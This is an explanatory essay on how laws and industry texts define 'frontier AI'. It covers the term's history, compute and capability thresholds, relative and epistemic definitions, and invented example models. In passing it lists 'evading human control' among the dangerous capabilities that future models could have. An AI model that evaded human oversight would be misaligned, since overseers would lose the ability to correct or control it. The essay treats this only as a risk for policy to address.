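# Defining frontier AI: relative capability, emergent abilities and the problem of a fixed threshold

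## What "frontier AI" means and the terms needed to define it

Policymakers, researchers and AI companies use "frontier AI" to mean the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May 2026 memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven such models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Newer releases have since made the list out of date. Sexton did not state what test a model had to meet to be included.

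A vague definition matters most once a government attaches duties to the label, such as safety testing or incident reports, because a company then has to know whether its model counts. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that when the definition is vague, some companies overcomply out of caution, others break the rule without meaning to, and the public pays for more litigation and gets less protection. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* noted in November 2026 that the term still had no agreed definition.

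### The basic vocabulary

A model is the part of an AI product that learns. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts these numbers until the model does its task well. A language model is usually trained first to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) remark in *Frontier AI Regulation* on how broad a range of abilities this simple task produces.

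A system is what a company builds around a model. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs models such as GPT-5.5 and adds a chat window, tools and filters. Sexton expects that legal rules written for models will not cover systems such as OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork, which let a model operate a computer.

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. One such model might translate menus for a travel app and answer customers' questions for a bank. "General-purpose AI" means nearly the same thing, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably. According to Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, "foundation model" emphasizes the model's place in the supply chain, as the base for other products, while "general-purpose AI" emphasizes the range of things the model can do. An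 assistant that can draft letters and explain tax forms is general-purpose, whereas a program that only composes music is narrow.

Most definitions of frontier AI build on one of these two terms, so they exclude narrow models, even dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues accept this exclusion. They cite a narrow drug-discovery program that generated more than 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons, when researchers set it to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. They would leave such programs to more targeted laws. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), however, includes models at the frontier of a specialised field, along with the agents and robots that developers build on them.

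Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Sexton compares it to counting how often the beads move on an abacus. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimals, such as 3.2 × 1.5. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as large. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each continuously performing 10^15 operations a second. The chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^26 in nearly four months. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the computing alone for a 10^26 run would cost roughly $100 million or more. These figures exclude inference compute, which a model uses each time it answers a question.

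A benchmark is a set of tasks for testing AI models. Every model does the same tasks and is scored in the same way, so the scores can be compared.

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. The minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for maturity. A law that bars everyone under 17 from driving is over-inclusive because it bars some careful sixteen-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it lets reckless adults drive. Rules for AI often use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* therefore calls compute "a proxy for a proxy" and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies easily become disconnected from their purpose.

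### Where the term came from

Nobody seems to have established who coined the phrase "frontier AI". In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI, wrote that OpenAI had. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, asked for the source, and their exchange prompted a search of newspaper and journal databases, described in Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023). The earliest clear uses it found date from 2018, five years before the policy debate, and several come from China. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". A month later *CIO Magazine* wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". The first journal articles, one on medicine and one on finance, date from 2019 and are also by Chinese researchers.

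In these early examples, "frontier" means cutting-edge, and the phrase describes a field of research rather than a class of models. A keyword search can miss earlier uses, so the phrase was in use by 2018 but may be older.

The policy meaning took shape within about six months in 2023. In May, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) already used the term "frontier AI developers". It loosely defined the frontier as models that are close to the best existing ones or better, and that also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. On 6 July, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models by their potential danger, as highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, 2023). The joint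 announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models by comparison with existing ones and limited membership to organisations that develop and deploy them.

The British government then adopted the term. In April it had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and by September it had renamed this body the Frontier AI Taskforce. It explained the new name in almost exactly the same words as a July blog post by three people who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. On 1 and 2 November it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, with the risks of frontier AI on the agenda.

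Stilgoe's claim about the coinage looks wrong, or at least unsupported, but his larger complaint does not depend on it. He objected that the government had let the AI industry set the agenda, at the expense of people's actual hopes and fears about AI. Staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did help write both of the 2023 papers, and four companies with a stake in any future rule put the word "frontier" in the name of their joint body.

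So the term reached policymakers with two meanings, one based on a model's danger and the other on its position relative to other models. The two give different results once models improve. GPT-4 was at the cutting edge in 2023, but *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum post from that year, pointed out that it would presumably stop being a frontier model once a much more powerful successor appeared. Under the danger-based meaning, a model stays in the category for as long as it could do severe harm, however many better ones exist. Anderljung and colleagues disagreed about the definition, and some would have preferred to define frontier development as work towards new and broad capabilities, because a regulator could identify it without first judging how dangerous a model is.

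### Two neighbouring terms

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a terminology review also published by the Institute for Law & AI, collects 101 definitions of 69 terms. About twenty of these definitions are for artificial general intelligence (AGI). They differ, but most compare AI with humans, defining an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Frontier AI, in the sense of position, is defined by comparison with other models. Some model is therefore always at the frontier, whether or not AGI exists, and a system that reached human level would still be an AGI after better systems had replaced it at the frontier.

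"Dual-use foundation model" is an American legal term from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the definition in full. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and has a wide range of uses. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. The definition does not compare models with one another, so a model well behind the best could still qualify.

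### Drawing the line

There are four main ways to decide which models count as frontier models.

- By relative position: a model counts if it matches, beats or comes close to the best models of the day.
- By training compute: a model counts if its training took more than a set number of FLOP.
- By measured capability: a model counts if it reaches a set level on tests, whether of general ability or of particular dangerous skills.
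- By size of developer: the duties fall on companies above a certain revenue or level of spending, and reach the models through them.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* finds versions of the first three in the literature. Lawmakers added training cost. The final text of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, covered a newly trained model only if its training had cost more than $100 million, a condition that in practice would have spared small developers.

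Anderljung and colleagues base their criteria for a good definition on a list that Jonas Schuett, one of their co-authors, had drawn up for legal definitions of AI in general. A definition should be neither over-inclusive nor under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. They add that a developer should be able to tell before training starts whether a planned model will fall under the rule. For frontier AI, these points amount to four demands.

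The definition has to cover the models that lawmakers meant to cover, and careful drafters can fail at this. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s aimed to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, and its text banned placing them "in orbit". *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit. The treaty's wording was a proxy for its aim, and it did not cover this system.

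Developers also have to know in advance whether a model will count as frontier AI, at least where a rule governs training as well as release. A duty to assess risks before training means little if nobody can tell whether it applies until the model is finished.

Outsiders have to be able to check whether a model meets the definition, or each company will decide for itself whether the law covers it. A regulator can verify a count of operations, but a phrase like "high levels of performance" leaves room for argument about which tests to run and how to score them.

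Finally, the definition has to remain useful over time. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model each year. Eventually, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold will be as capable as the most advanced models were when the threshold was set.

These demands conflict. Developers plan their training compute carefully, for both financial and technical reasons, so they know early whether a model will cross a compute threshold, but the threshold goes out of date. Measured capability is closer to what worries lawmakers and stays meaningful as training methods improve, but nobody can measure it until the model exists. Risk is closer still to those worries but even harder to measure. A developer's size is easy to read from its accounts but is a poor guide to what any one of its models can do. Anderljung and colleagues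 considered several candidates and found none fully satisfying.

A definition based on relative position is the least likely to become outdated, because the comparison changes whenever the best models do. But it is awkward to apply in advance, since a developer planning a six-month training run would have to guess which rival models will be on the market when the run ends.

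## Frontier AI defined by comparison with the most advanced models

Most definitions of frontier AI that compare models with the most advanced ones use nearly the same phrase, which emerged in 2023. They differ by a word or two, but those words change which models count as frontier AI.

### The texts

Shevlane and colleagues gave the earliest version in May 2023, loosely defining a frontier model as one that is "close to, or exceeding, the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and also different from other models. They included the first condition because a more capable model can do more things, including harmful ones, and the second because researchers understand a new kind of model less well. Anderljung and colleagues quoted the definition in a footnote that July to support their point that a model may be risky simply because it differs from its predecessors. Seven people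 worked on both papers.

Google and its three partners used a stricter definition when they announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. They defined frontier models as large-scale models with a wide range of uses that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

The UK government then used a looser definition, which also includes models that only match the most advanced ones. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and discussion paper *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks* (2023) both describe highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The government wrote that it had built on definitions from companies and civil society. It did not name any, but the wording is very close to the Forum's. It also wrote that it was still working out where the frontier was.

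In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. Its definition of frontier AI keeps the British comparison with the most advanced models and adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, promising to publish safety frameworks for their frontier AI. The full text is in AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) omits the word "today's" and covers "models or systems" that match or exceed "the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

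The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" in *Article 3*, point 64, as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose ...". Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model with such capabilities is a model "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Maldonado's 2026 commentary, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is inferior to the most advanced ones.

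### Which definitions are still in use

Of these definitions, only the EU's has legal force in 2026. The Seoul commitments are voluntary but active. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that four more companies had joined by December 2025 and that twelve companies had published safety policies. The Bletchley Declaration remains in place as a political statement, and New Zealand joined it in October 2024. The status of the British definition is less certain. Officials wrote it "for the purposes of the Summit", in a paper marked as not representing government policy, yet the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* calls it the government's chosen definition.

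By September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum had replaced its original test for a frontier model. On its *Our mission* page, the Forum now defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". It says it wanted a definition wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations able to help with its work could take part. Amazon and Meta have since joined the four founders, according to the Forum's *Membership* page.

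### What the small differences do

The Forum's 2023 definition required a frontier model to exceed existing models. Read literally, this excluded every model on the market, because a released model is itself an existing model and cannot exceed itself. Members had to deploy frontier models as well as develop them, so on this reading no company could have joined. A more lenient reading compares each model with all the others, but then only the current leader qualifies. Four companies founded the Forum together, so they evidently applied the definition loosely.

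"Match or exceed" clearly includes the leading model. Whether any other model qualifies depends on how the plural in "most advanced models" is read. If a new model has to match the best of them, almost none will qualify, but if matching any of them is enough, the threshold falls to the level of the weakest. The British discussion paper gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of frontier AI. ChatGPT then ran on both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The same paper notes that GPT-3.5 scored below most humans on calculus questions, while GPT-4 reached roughly the human median. Counting both as frontier AI allows a wide margin that the definition does not mention.

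The Bletchley sentence is grammatically ambiguous because it is unclear whether "match or exceed" applies to narrow AI, which is mentioned earlier in the sentence. If it does, a program for designing proteins has to match the most advanced models at something, but the text does not specify what. If it does not, the program qualifies on its potential for harm alone. The second reading fits the diagram of the summit's scope in the British discussion paper, which lists dangerous narrow AI and frontier AI as separate items.

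The word "systems", added at Seoul, matters because a company can improve a system without changing the model inside it, for example by adding a web browser, writing better prompts, or wrapping the model in software that splits a job into steps. The text compares systems with models, so a well-equipped system built on a weaker model could count as frontier AI by matching the best model working without tools.

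### Danger instead of rank

Anderljung and colleagues quoted a relative definition but used their own, which covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade human control. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they propose would be taken before anyone knows what a model can do.

They still treat a model's rank as evidence of how dangerous it might be. In 2023 they thought no deployed model was dangerous enough to qualify, but they advised regulators to assume the next state-of-the-art models might be. Once regulators learned which training runs produce dangerous models, they could cover those runs even when the resulting models were well behind the most advanced ones. The category could also shrink without any change in the ranking, for example if society became better at defending itself against AI-assisted attacks.

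### The common structure

The relative definitions are all variations on one inequality. A model m is a frontier model at time t if

c(m) ≥ F(t) − d

Here c(m) is the capability score of model m, and F(t) is the best score at time t in the reference set, the models used for comparison. The margin d is how far below F(t) a model can score and still count as frontier.

If "match or exceed" is read strictly, d is zero. "Exceed" alone changes ≥ to >. "Close to" makes d larger than zero without giving a figure. Shevlane and colleagues also replace the best score with an average, which lowers the bar further if they meant an average over several leading models, but their footnote suggests an average over tests. The Forum's current test sets its margin in time rather than points, since it takes F from models that have been in wide use for at least a year.

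To apply the inequality, someone has to make four choices, and the texts leave most of them open.

One problem with defining frontier AI by comparison is deciding which models to compare against. "The most advanced models" is nearly circular, because nobody can tell which models qualify without ranking them first. The EU limits the comparison to general-purpose models. The Forum limits it to widely deployed models but doesn't state how many users count as wide deployment.

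The inequality represents capability as a single number, but Shevlane and colleagues concede that calculating one involves many judgement calls about which evaluations to include and how to weight them. The Forum accepts either "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments", although a model might lead on school-style exams and trail on tests of hacking skill. For the EU's definition, the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a statistical method that condenses many benchmark results into a few numbers.

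With a margin of zero, only the top-scoring model counts as frontier. Two models half a point apart may swap places when testers repeat the test, and a company's legal duties would change as a result. A fixed margin in points works poorly near the top of a scale. If the best model scores 98 out of 100, a margin of five includes every model that scores 93 or more, even those that would do far worse than the best model on harder questions.

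The last choice is the date of the comparison. In the British and Bletchley texts, "today's" could mean the day of the summit or the day the definition is applied. If it means the day of the summit, the definition is a fixed threshold set by the best models of November 2023. The EU's text gives no date. A regulator could compare models when training ends, at release or every year, and might get a different answer each time, partly because the score of the model being assessed can change. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, states that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

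### An example with five models

Suppose a regulator compares all released models on 1 June of two successive years, using one test scored out of 100 and a margin of five points. The models and scores are invented.

| Model | Released | Score | 1 June, year 1 | 1 June, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | March, year 1 | 70 | Frontier | Not frontier |
| Birch | April, year 1 | 67 | Frontier | Not frontier |
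| Cedar | January, year 1 | 58 | Not frontier | Not frontier |
| Dogwood | February, year 2 | 84 | Not yet released | Frontier |
| Elm | April, year 2 | 80 | Not yet released | Frontier |

In year 1 the best score is 70, so the threshold is 65, and Alder and Birch count as frontier models. In year 2 the best score is 84 and the threshold is 79, so Alder and Birch no longer count, although neither model has changed. Whether their developers should then be free of their duties is disputed.

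The other definitions sort the same five models differently. With a margin of zero, only Dogwood counts in year 2. With a margin of fifteen points, the cutoff is 69, so Alder still counts but Birch does not. A danger-based rule that covers every model scoring 65 or more would include all but Cedar.

The Forum's current test has the slightly odd result that the best of the older models always counts as frontier, unless another one ties with it. By June of year 2, Alder, Birch and Cedar have all been in use for more than twelve months. Dogwood and Elm count because they beat all three. Alder also counts, because the test compares it with all *other* models of that age, and it beats Birch and Cedar.

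### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Developers finish and use models before they release them, and in 2026 the leading developers have models stronger than any they sell. Suppose Dogwood's maker also has a model called Fir, which scores 95 and nobody outside the company can use.

If the reference set includes Fir, the threshold rises to 90 and no model on the market still counts as a frontier model. Elm's developer would lose its duties because of a rival's secret model, and would have no way of knowing. A company could even exempt its own public products from regulation by training a better model and keeping it in-house.

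If the regulator leaves Fir out altogether, Dogwood and Elm remain covered but Fir, the most capable model, is not. On its face, the EU AI Act does something like this, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. A model outside that definition cannot raise the line or fall above it. The wording does not settle whether a company that uses an unreleased model for months to write its everyday software is using it for "development".

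The better solution is for the regulator to set the line without Fir but still test Fir against it. With the line at 79, Fir, Dogwood and Elm all count as frontier models. The Forum's current wording has this effect, probably by accident, because it requires wide deployment of the models used for comparison but not of the candidate. The signatories of the Seoul commitments promise to assess risks before deployment and to protect unreleased models from theft, so they plainly meant unreleased models to be candidates. AGORA's copy of the text does not specify whether unreleased models also belong in the reference set.

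However the definition is worded, outsiders still need to learn that Fir exists and how well it performs, and a regulator would have to get that information from the company.

### Models with different strengths

A single score hides the fact that models are good at different things. Take three more invented models, tested on coding and on biology.

| Model | Coding | Biology | Equal weights | 60% coding | 60% biology |
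|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorse | 90 | 60 | 75 | 78 | 72 |
| Hazel | 65 | 85 | 75 | 73 | 77 |
| Ivy | 78 | 74 | 76 | 76.4 | 75.6 |

Each model comes first under one of the three weightings. Ivy comes first with equal weights, although it is the best at neither subject. With no margin, whoever sets the weights decides which model is the frontier model.

A regulator could avoid weights by comparing the models subject by subject, but the results are no better. To "match or exceed the capabilities" of the most advanced models arguably means, read literally, to match the best score in every subject. None of the three models qualifies under that rule, because none has both 90 in coding and 85 in biology. If matching the best score in one subject is enough, Gorse and Hazel qualify and Ivy does not. A third rule would count any model that no single rival beats in every subject. All three models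 pass this rule, which becomes easier to satisfy as the regulator adds subjects.

A margin helps more than any of these rules. If a model counts as frontier when its weighted score is within five points of the highest, all three models qualify under all three weightings. This works because their scores are close together. A margin would still exclude a model that is excellent at biology and poor at everything else, which might be the model that a regulator worried about weapons most wants to cover.

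Anderljung and colleagues considered a variant that compares new models with the most capable ones already shown to lack dangerous capabilities. Only a model that exceeded these would be regulated, so the regulated group would narrow as regulators cleared more models. The ranking problem arises here too, because models have no scores to compare before training. A regulator would have to compare their inputs instead, and it is hard to predict whether a model with more computing power and data will be more capable than one with a more efficient algorithm. The details that would help are often trade secrets.

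### When the leader pulls away, or nobody moves

Suppose Dogwood had scored 98 instead of 84. With a five-point margin, the threshold would be 93, and Elm, at 80, would not count as frontier, even though it scored ten points higher than the previous year's best model, which did count. All of Dogwood's competitors would have been released from their duties because one company made a breakthrough.

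The Forum's test avoids this problem, because Elm still beats every model that has been in use for a year. But when progress is that fast, a twelve-month margin covers a wide range of scores. A new model scoring 71 would count as frontier alongside Dogwood at 98, and a regulator with a small staff might not want to treat them alike.

Suppose that progress stops, and 84 remains the best score for a decade. Under "match or exceed" with a margin, rivals gradually catch up until any competent developer's model is a frontier model. Under the Forum's original "exceed", new models stop qualifying. The Forum's current test is almost as strict in this case, because after a year Dogwood joins the models used for comparison, and a newcomer that only equals it does not outperform it. Dogwood itself still qualifies until another model that has been in use for a year ties with it. Then neither outperforms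 the other, and no model qualifies. Exact ties are rare, so in practice the label would go to whichever model was ahead by a fraction of a point.

Shevlane and colleagues also require a frontier model to be different from other models, which addresses the problem of a standstill in AI progress. A close copy of Dogwood would be capable enough to count, but their definition would exclude it because it would be too similar to models that researchers had already had years to study.

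## The case for a definition that moves, and the objections to it

A relative definition is awkward to apply, and lawmakers could avoid most of the trouble by writing down a figure and leaving it alone. The argument for putting up with the trouble has three premises:

1. The least understood risks lie in models more capable than any that researchers have studied.
2. Nobody can list beforehand what those models will be able to do.
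3. Any fixed figure soon describes ordinary models.

If so, a law aimed at poorly understood models needs a threshold that moves as the best models improve. All three premises are roughly right, but they don't fully support this conclusion.

### Why new dangers tend to appear at the top

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use a simple model to explain why the biggest spenders usually meet new abilities first. They write a model's performance as

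p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute. The function f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance. Chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so both functions rise over time.

One result, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The other, the performance effect, is that the same budget buys a better model. Small developers therefore reach the leaders' earlier level, while the leaders move on to abilities not seen before in any model. Pilz and colleagues give the example of GPT-4, whose training run was the first above 10^25 FLOP and produced new abilities in mathematics and coding.

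The pattern has exceptions. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help people develop biological weapons. The leaders' advantage also shrinks wherever performance can barely improve further, as happened long ago with reading handwritten digits.

A model may still not be fully understood when better ones overtake it. Anderljung and colleagues report that, years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction in a way nobody had documented. Such surprises are presumably less common after millions of people have used a model.

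### The unexpected capabilities problem

Anderljung and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities can arise without anyone predicting them and then go unnoticed, both during development and after release. A language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its skill at a particular task, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve suddenly. Some researchers dispute this and attribute the jumps to the way tests score answers. Even without sudden jumps, a general-purpose model can attempt too many tasks for anyone to test them all.

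A model can also gain abilities after its release. Customers fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data). Users find better prompts, and asking a model to reason step by step can improve its answers. Programmers connect it to calculators, search engines and other software. A developer's tests before release can therefore miss abilities that emerge later. If the developer has published the model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them, even if the new abilities show that it should have kept them private.

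Still, Anderljung and colleagues list several of the dangers themselves: helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control. Developers test for some of these. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner welcomes "uplift trials", experiments that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

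Nobody can predict which model will first have a listed ability, or show that the list is complete. But a regulator can design a test for a listed danger and apply it to any model, whatever its rank. A law therefore needs another way to select models, such as comparing them with the most capable ones, only for dangers missing from the list.

### What happens to a fixed figure

When the Biden administration chose a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 2023, no model on the market had used that much compute. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that more than 200 notable models will have passed it by 2030. A regime meant to be exceptional would then apply to a large part of the industry, and Maldonado calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk.

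But models that meet a fixed compute figure can still be dangerous once they are no longer the most advanced. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone make a weapon, two hundred such models are a bigger problem than one, and lawmakers should want to cover them all. Maldonado's complaint is fair if most of the newly covered models are benign, which depends on what they can do rather than how common they are.

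This exposes a gap in the argument for a moving line. The premises justify lawmakers in adding each new, stronger model to the category, but not in removing older ones. A relative definition does both, because raising the line to keep attention on the newest models also removes some of the least capable models from the category.

### Lines that follow knowledge instead of rank

Two other kinds of definition move as well, but they move when regulators learn something rather than when a company releases a better model.

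Anderljung and colleagues considered a known-safe comparison, which would cover only models more capable than the best one regulators have cleared, regardless of who is in the lead. The reasoning is that if a capable model has turned out to be harmless, a weaker one should be too.

Suppose regulators have cleared Alder, the invented model that scores 70. Elm, at 80, and Dogwood, at 84, both count as frontier models. If tests then show that Elm is harmless, the line rises to 80. If tests show that Dogwood could help a novice make a weapon, Dogwood stays in the category even after ten better models have appeared, although it would have dropped out under a relative definition.

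The reasoning fails when models do not gain abilities in a fixed order. Suppose a new model, Juniper, scores 90 and is harmless because its developer left biology out of its training. Clearing Juniper would raise the threshold to 90 and also clear Dogwood, the dangerous model. To avoid this, a regulator would have to compare the models ability by ability.

The unexpected capabilities problem also makes it nearly impossible to prove that a model lacks every dangerous ability. Anderljung and colleagues propose deployment rules that offer a practical substitute for proof. If a risk assessment finds no severe risk but leaves real uncertainty, the developer would monitor the model closely for a period, perhaps twelve months. Regulators could then classify the model as posing no severe risk if no clear evidence of one had emerged. Anderljung and colleagues also propose that standards limit a new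 model's training compute to a set multiple of that used for the largest model known to be safe.

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the other kind, an "epistemic" definition, under which a model counts as frontier until regulators understand it. The American Toxic Substances Control Act already works in a similar way. It prohibits companies from manufacturing a "new chemical substance" without a licence. A substance is new if it is not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. The list includes some dangerous chemicals because regulators are familiar with them and can deal with their known risks separately.

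Under such a definition, a model would leave the category once regulators were familiar enough with its abilities and risks. This fits the first two premises better than a relative definition does, since both premises are about ignorance. It would also work if AI progress stopped, because regulators would go on studying the existing models and the category would gradually empty.

The comparison with chemicals is less helpful for applying the rule. A chemist can establish whether a substance is the one on the list, but an AI model changes every time someone fine-tunes it, and the analogy gives no way to decide how much change makes it a new model. Someone also has to decide when regulators understand a model well enough. The Institute for Law & AI's paper concludes that lawmakers would probably need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or an official with the power to classify models by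 a set procedure. The 10^26 FLOP threshold was partly a proxy of this kind. The most capable models at the time had used 5 × 10^25 FLOP or less, so a model above the threshold would have used at least twice as much compute as any that regulators had seen.

The three definitions differ most clearly on models that are dangerous but familiar, or unfamiliar but not very strong. In this table, "yes" means the model counts as frontier.

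| Model | Relative definition | Known-safe comparison | Epistemic definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New leader that nobody has studied | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Current leader, thoroughly tested and harmless | Yes | No | No |
| Former leader, well understood and dangerous | No | Yes | No |
| New mid-ranking model built by an unfamiliar method | No | Only if it beats the best cleared model | Yes |

### A dangerous model stays dangerous

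The former leader in the table is the hardest case for a relative definition. Suppose Dogwood can guide a novice through making a deadly virus. While it is among the best models, its developer has to assess its risks, guard its parameters against theft and report incidents. Then a rival releases a model that scores 98, the threshold rises to 93, and those duties lapse, even though Dogwood can still give the same instructions.

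The danger may even have grown by then, because more people can get a similar model. Toner distinguishes between frontier targets, where a policy covers whichever systems are most advanced at the time, and fixed-capability targets, where it covers a particular ability in any system. Helping a novice to hack the power grid or to engineer smallpox in a garage is a fixed capability. Such a capability may be enormously expensive when it first appears, but the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

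Anderljung and colleagues give examples of how fast this can happen. In February 2023 Meta offered the parameters of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week users had posted them on several public websites. The next month a group at Stanford spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by fine-tuning LLaMA. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* stresses that once a capable model runs on someone's own computer, nobody can monitor what that person asks it or make it refuse.

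The objection is therefore strongest for new models that trail the leaders. Duties on the original developer achieve little once its model has been widely copied. But a small company that trains an equal of Dogwood three years later has no frontier duties under a relative definition, even though it could still test the model before publishing the parameters, or decide to keep it private.

Covering every model above a fixed level of danger also requires more and more oversight over time. Toner asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that even real nuclear controls have required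 a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and that they were workable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

### Whether society adapts in time

Defenders of a moving line can reply that a model's danger depends partly on the world around it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI ability at a given level of spread. For example, an AI that writes convincing fraudulent emails does less damage once banks confirm large payments by phone. The European Commission's 2025 Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says that the list of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models.

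Pilz and colleagues suggest that the largest developers could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Even if the attackers had equally good models, the largest developers could still run more copies.

Toner's version of the reply depends less on AI. She uses "adaptation buffer" to mean the time between when a dangerous ability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available. If researchers see in 2027 that models will soon help novices make known viruses, and cheap models can do it in 2029, the buffer is two years. In that time governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and monitor outbreaks better. Better forecasts lengthen the buffer, as does delaying the open release of the newest models.

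All of this makes it reasonable for a model to leave the category eventually, but not simply because a rival has released a better one. A relative definition would drop Dogwood at that point, whether or not anyone had bought the protective equipment. The faster AI improves, the sooner dangerous models drop out and the less time people have had to prepare for them. Toner acknowledges that adaptation might fail if progress is very rapid and several new threats arrive within a few years.

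It might also fail for particular threats. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein predictor may not find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In biology, the attacker may have the easier job even if the defender has the better model.

Defenders are better placed in software, where they can often patch a flaw in days, but a patch helps only those who install it. Attackers might begin pairing automated tools with cheap open models. Even if good security practice would stop nearly all of their attacks, many organisations may have neglected it.

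Models well behind the frontier would then do real damage, which would be a reason not to drop a model from the definition merely because it has fallen behind. The damage would be a weaker objection to adaptation, since the defences would exist and slow uptake is roughly what one would expect partway through a buffer. The buffer could still run out before everyone had adopted the defences, and Toner warns that overhauling the security of critical infrastructure may turn out to be extremely difficult.

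The EU has a partial safeguard in that, according to the European Commission, it can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the model falls below the compute threshold. But the law requires the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. An old model with an enormous number of users might qualify because of its impact, but a little-used model that was dangerous in 2026 and is mediocre by 2030 would be hard to fit under that wording.

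Lawmakers can get most of what both sides want by using a moving threshold to find unfamiliar models and a separate, fixed test for each danger they already know about. Toner's distinction supports this approach. She argues against trying to stop the spread of AI but considers tracking the frontier feasible, because it involves only the largest and most expensive systems. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* likewise defends "frontier AI" as a useful name for the most advanced models, but warns that AI governance should not focus on them alone.

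### Objections to the word itself

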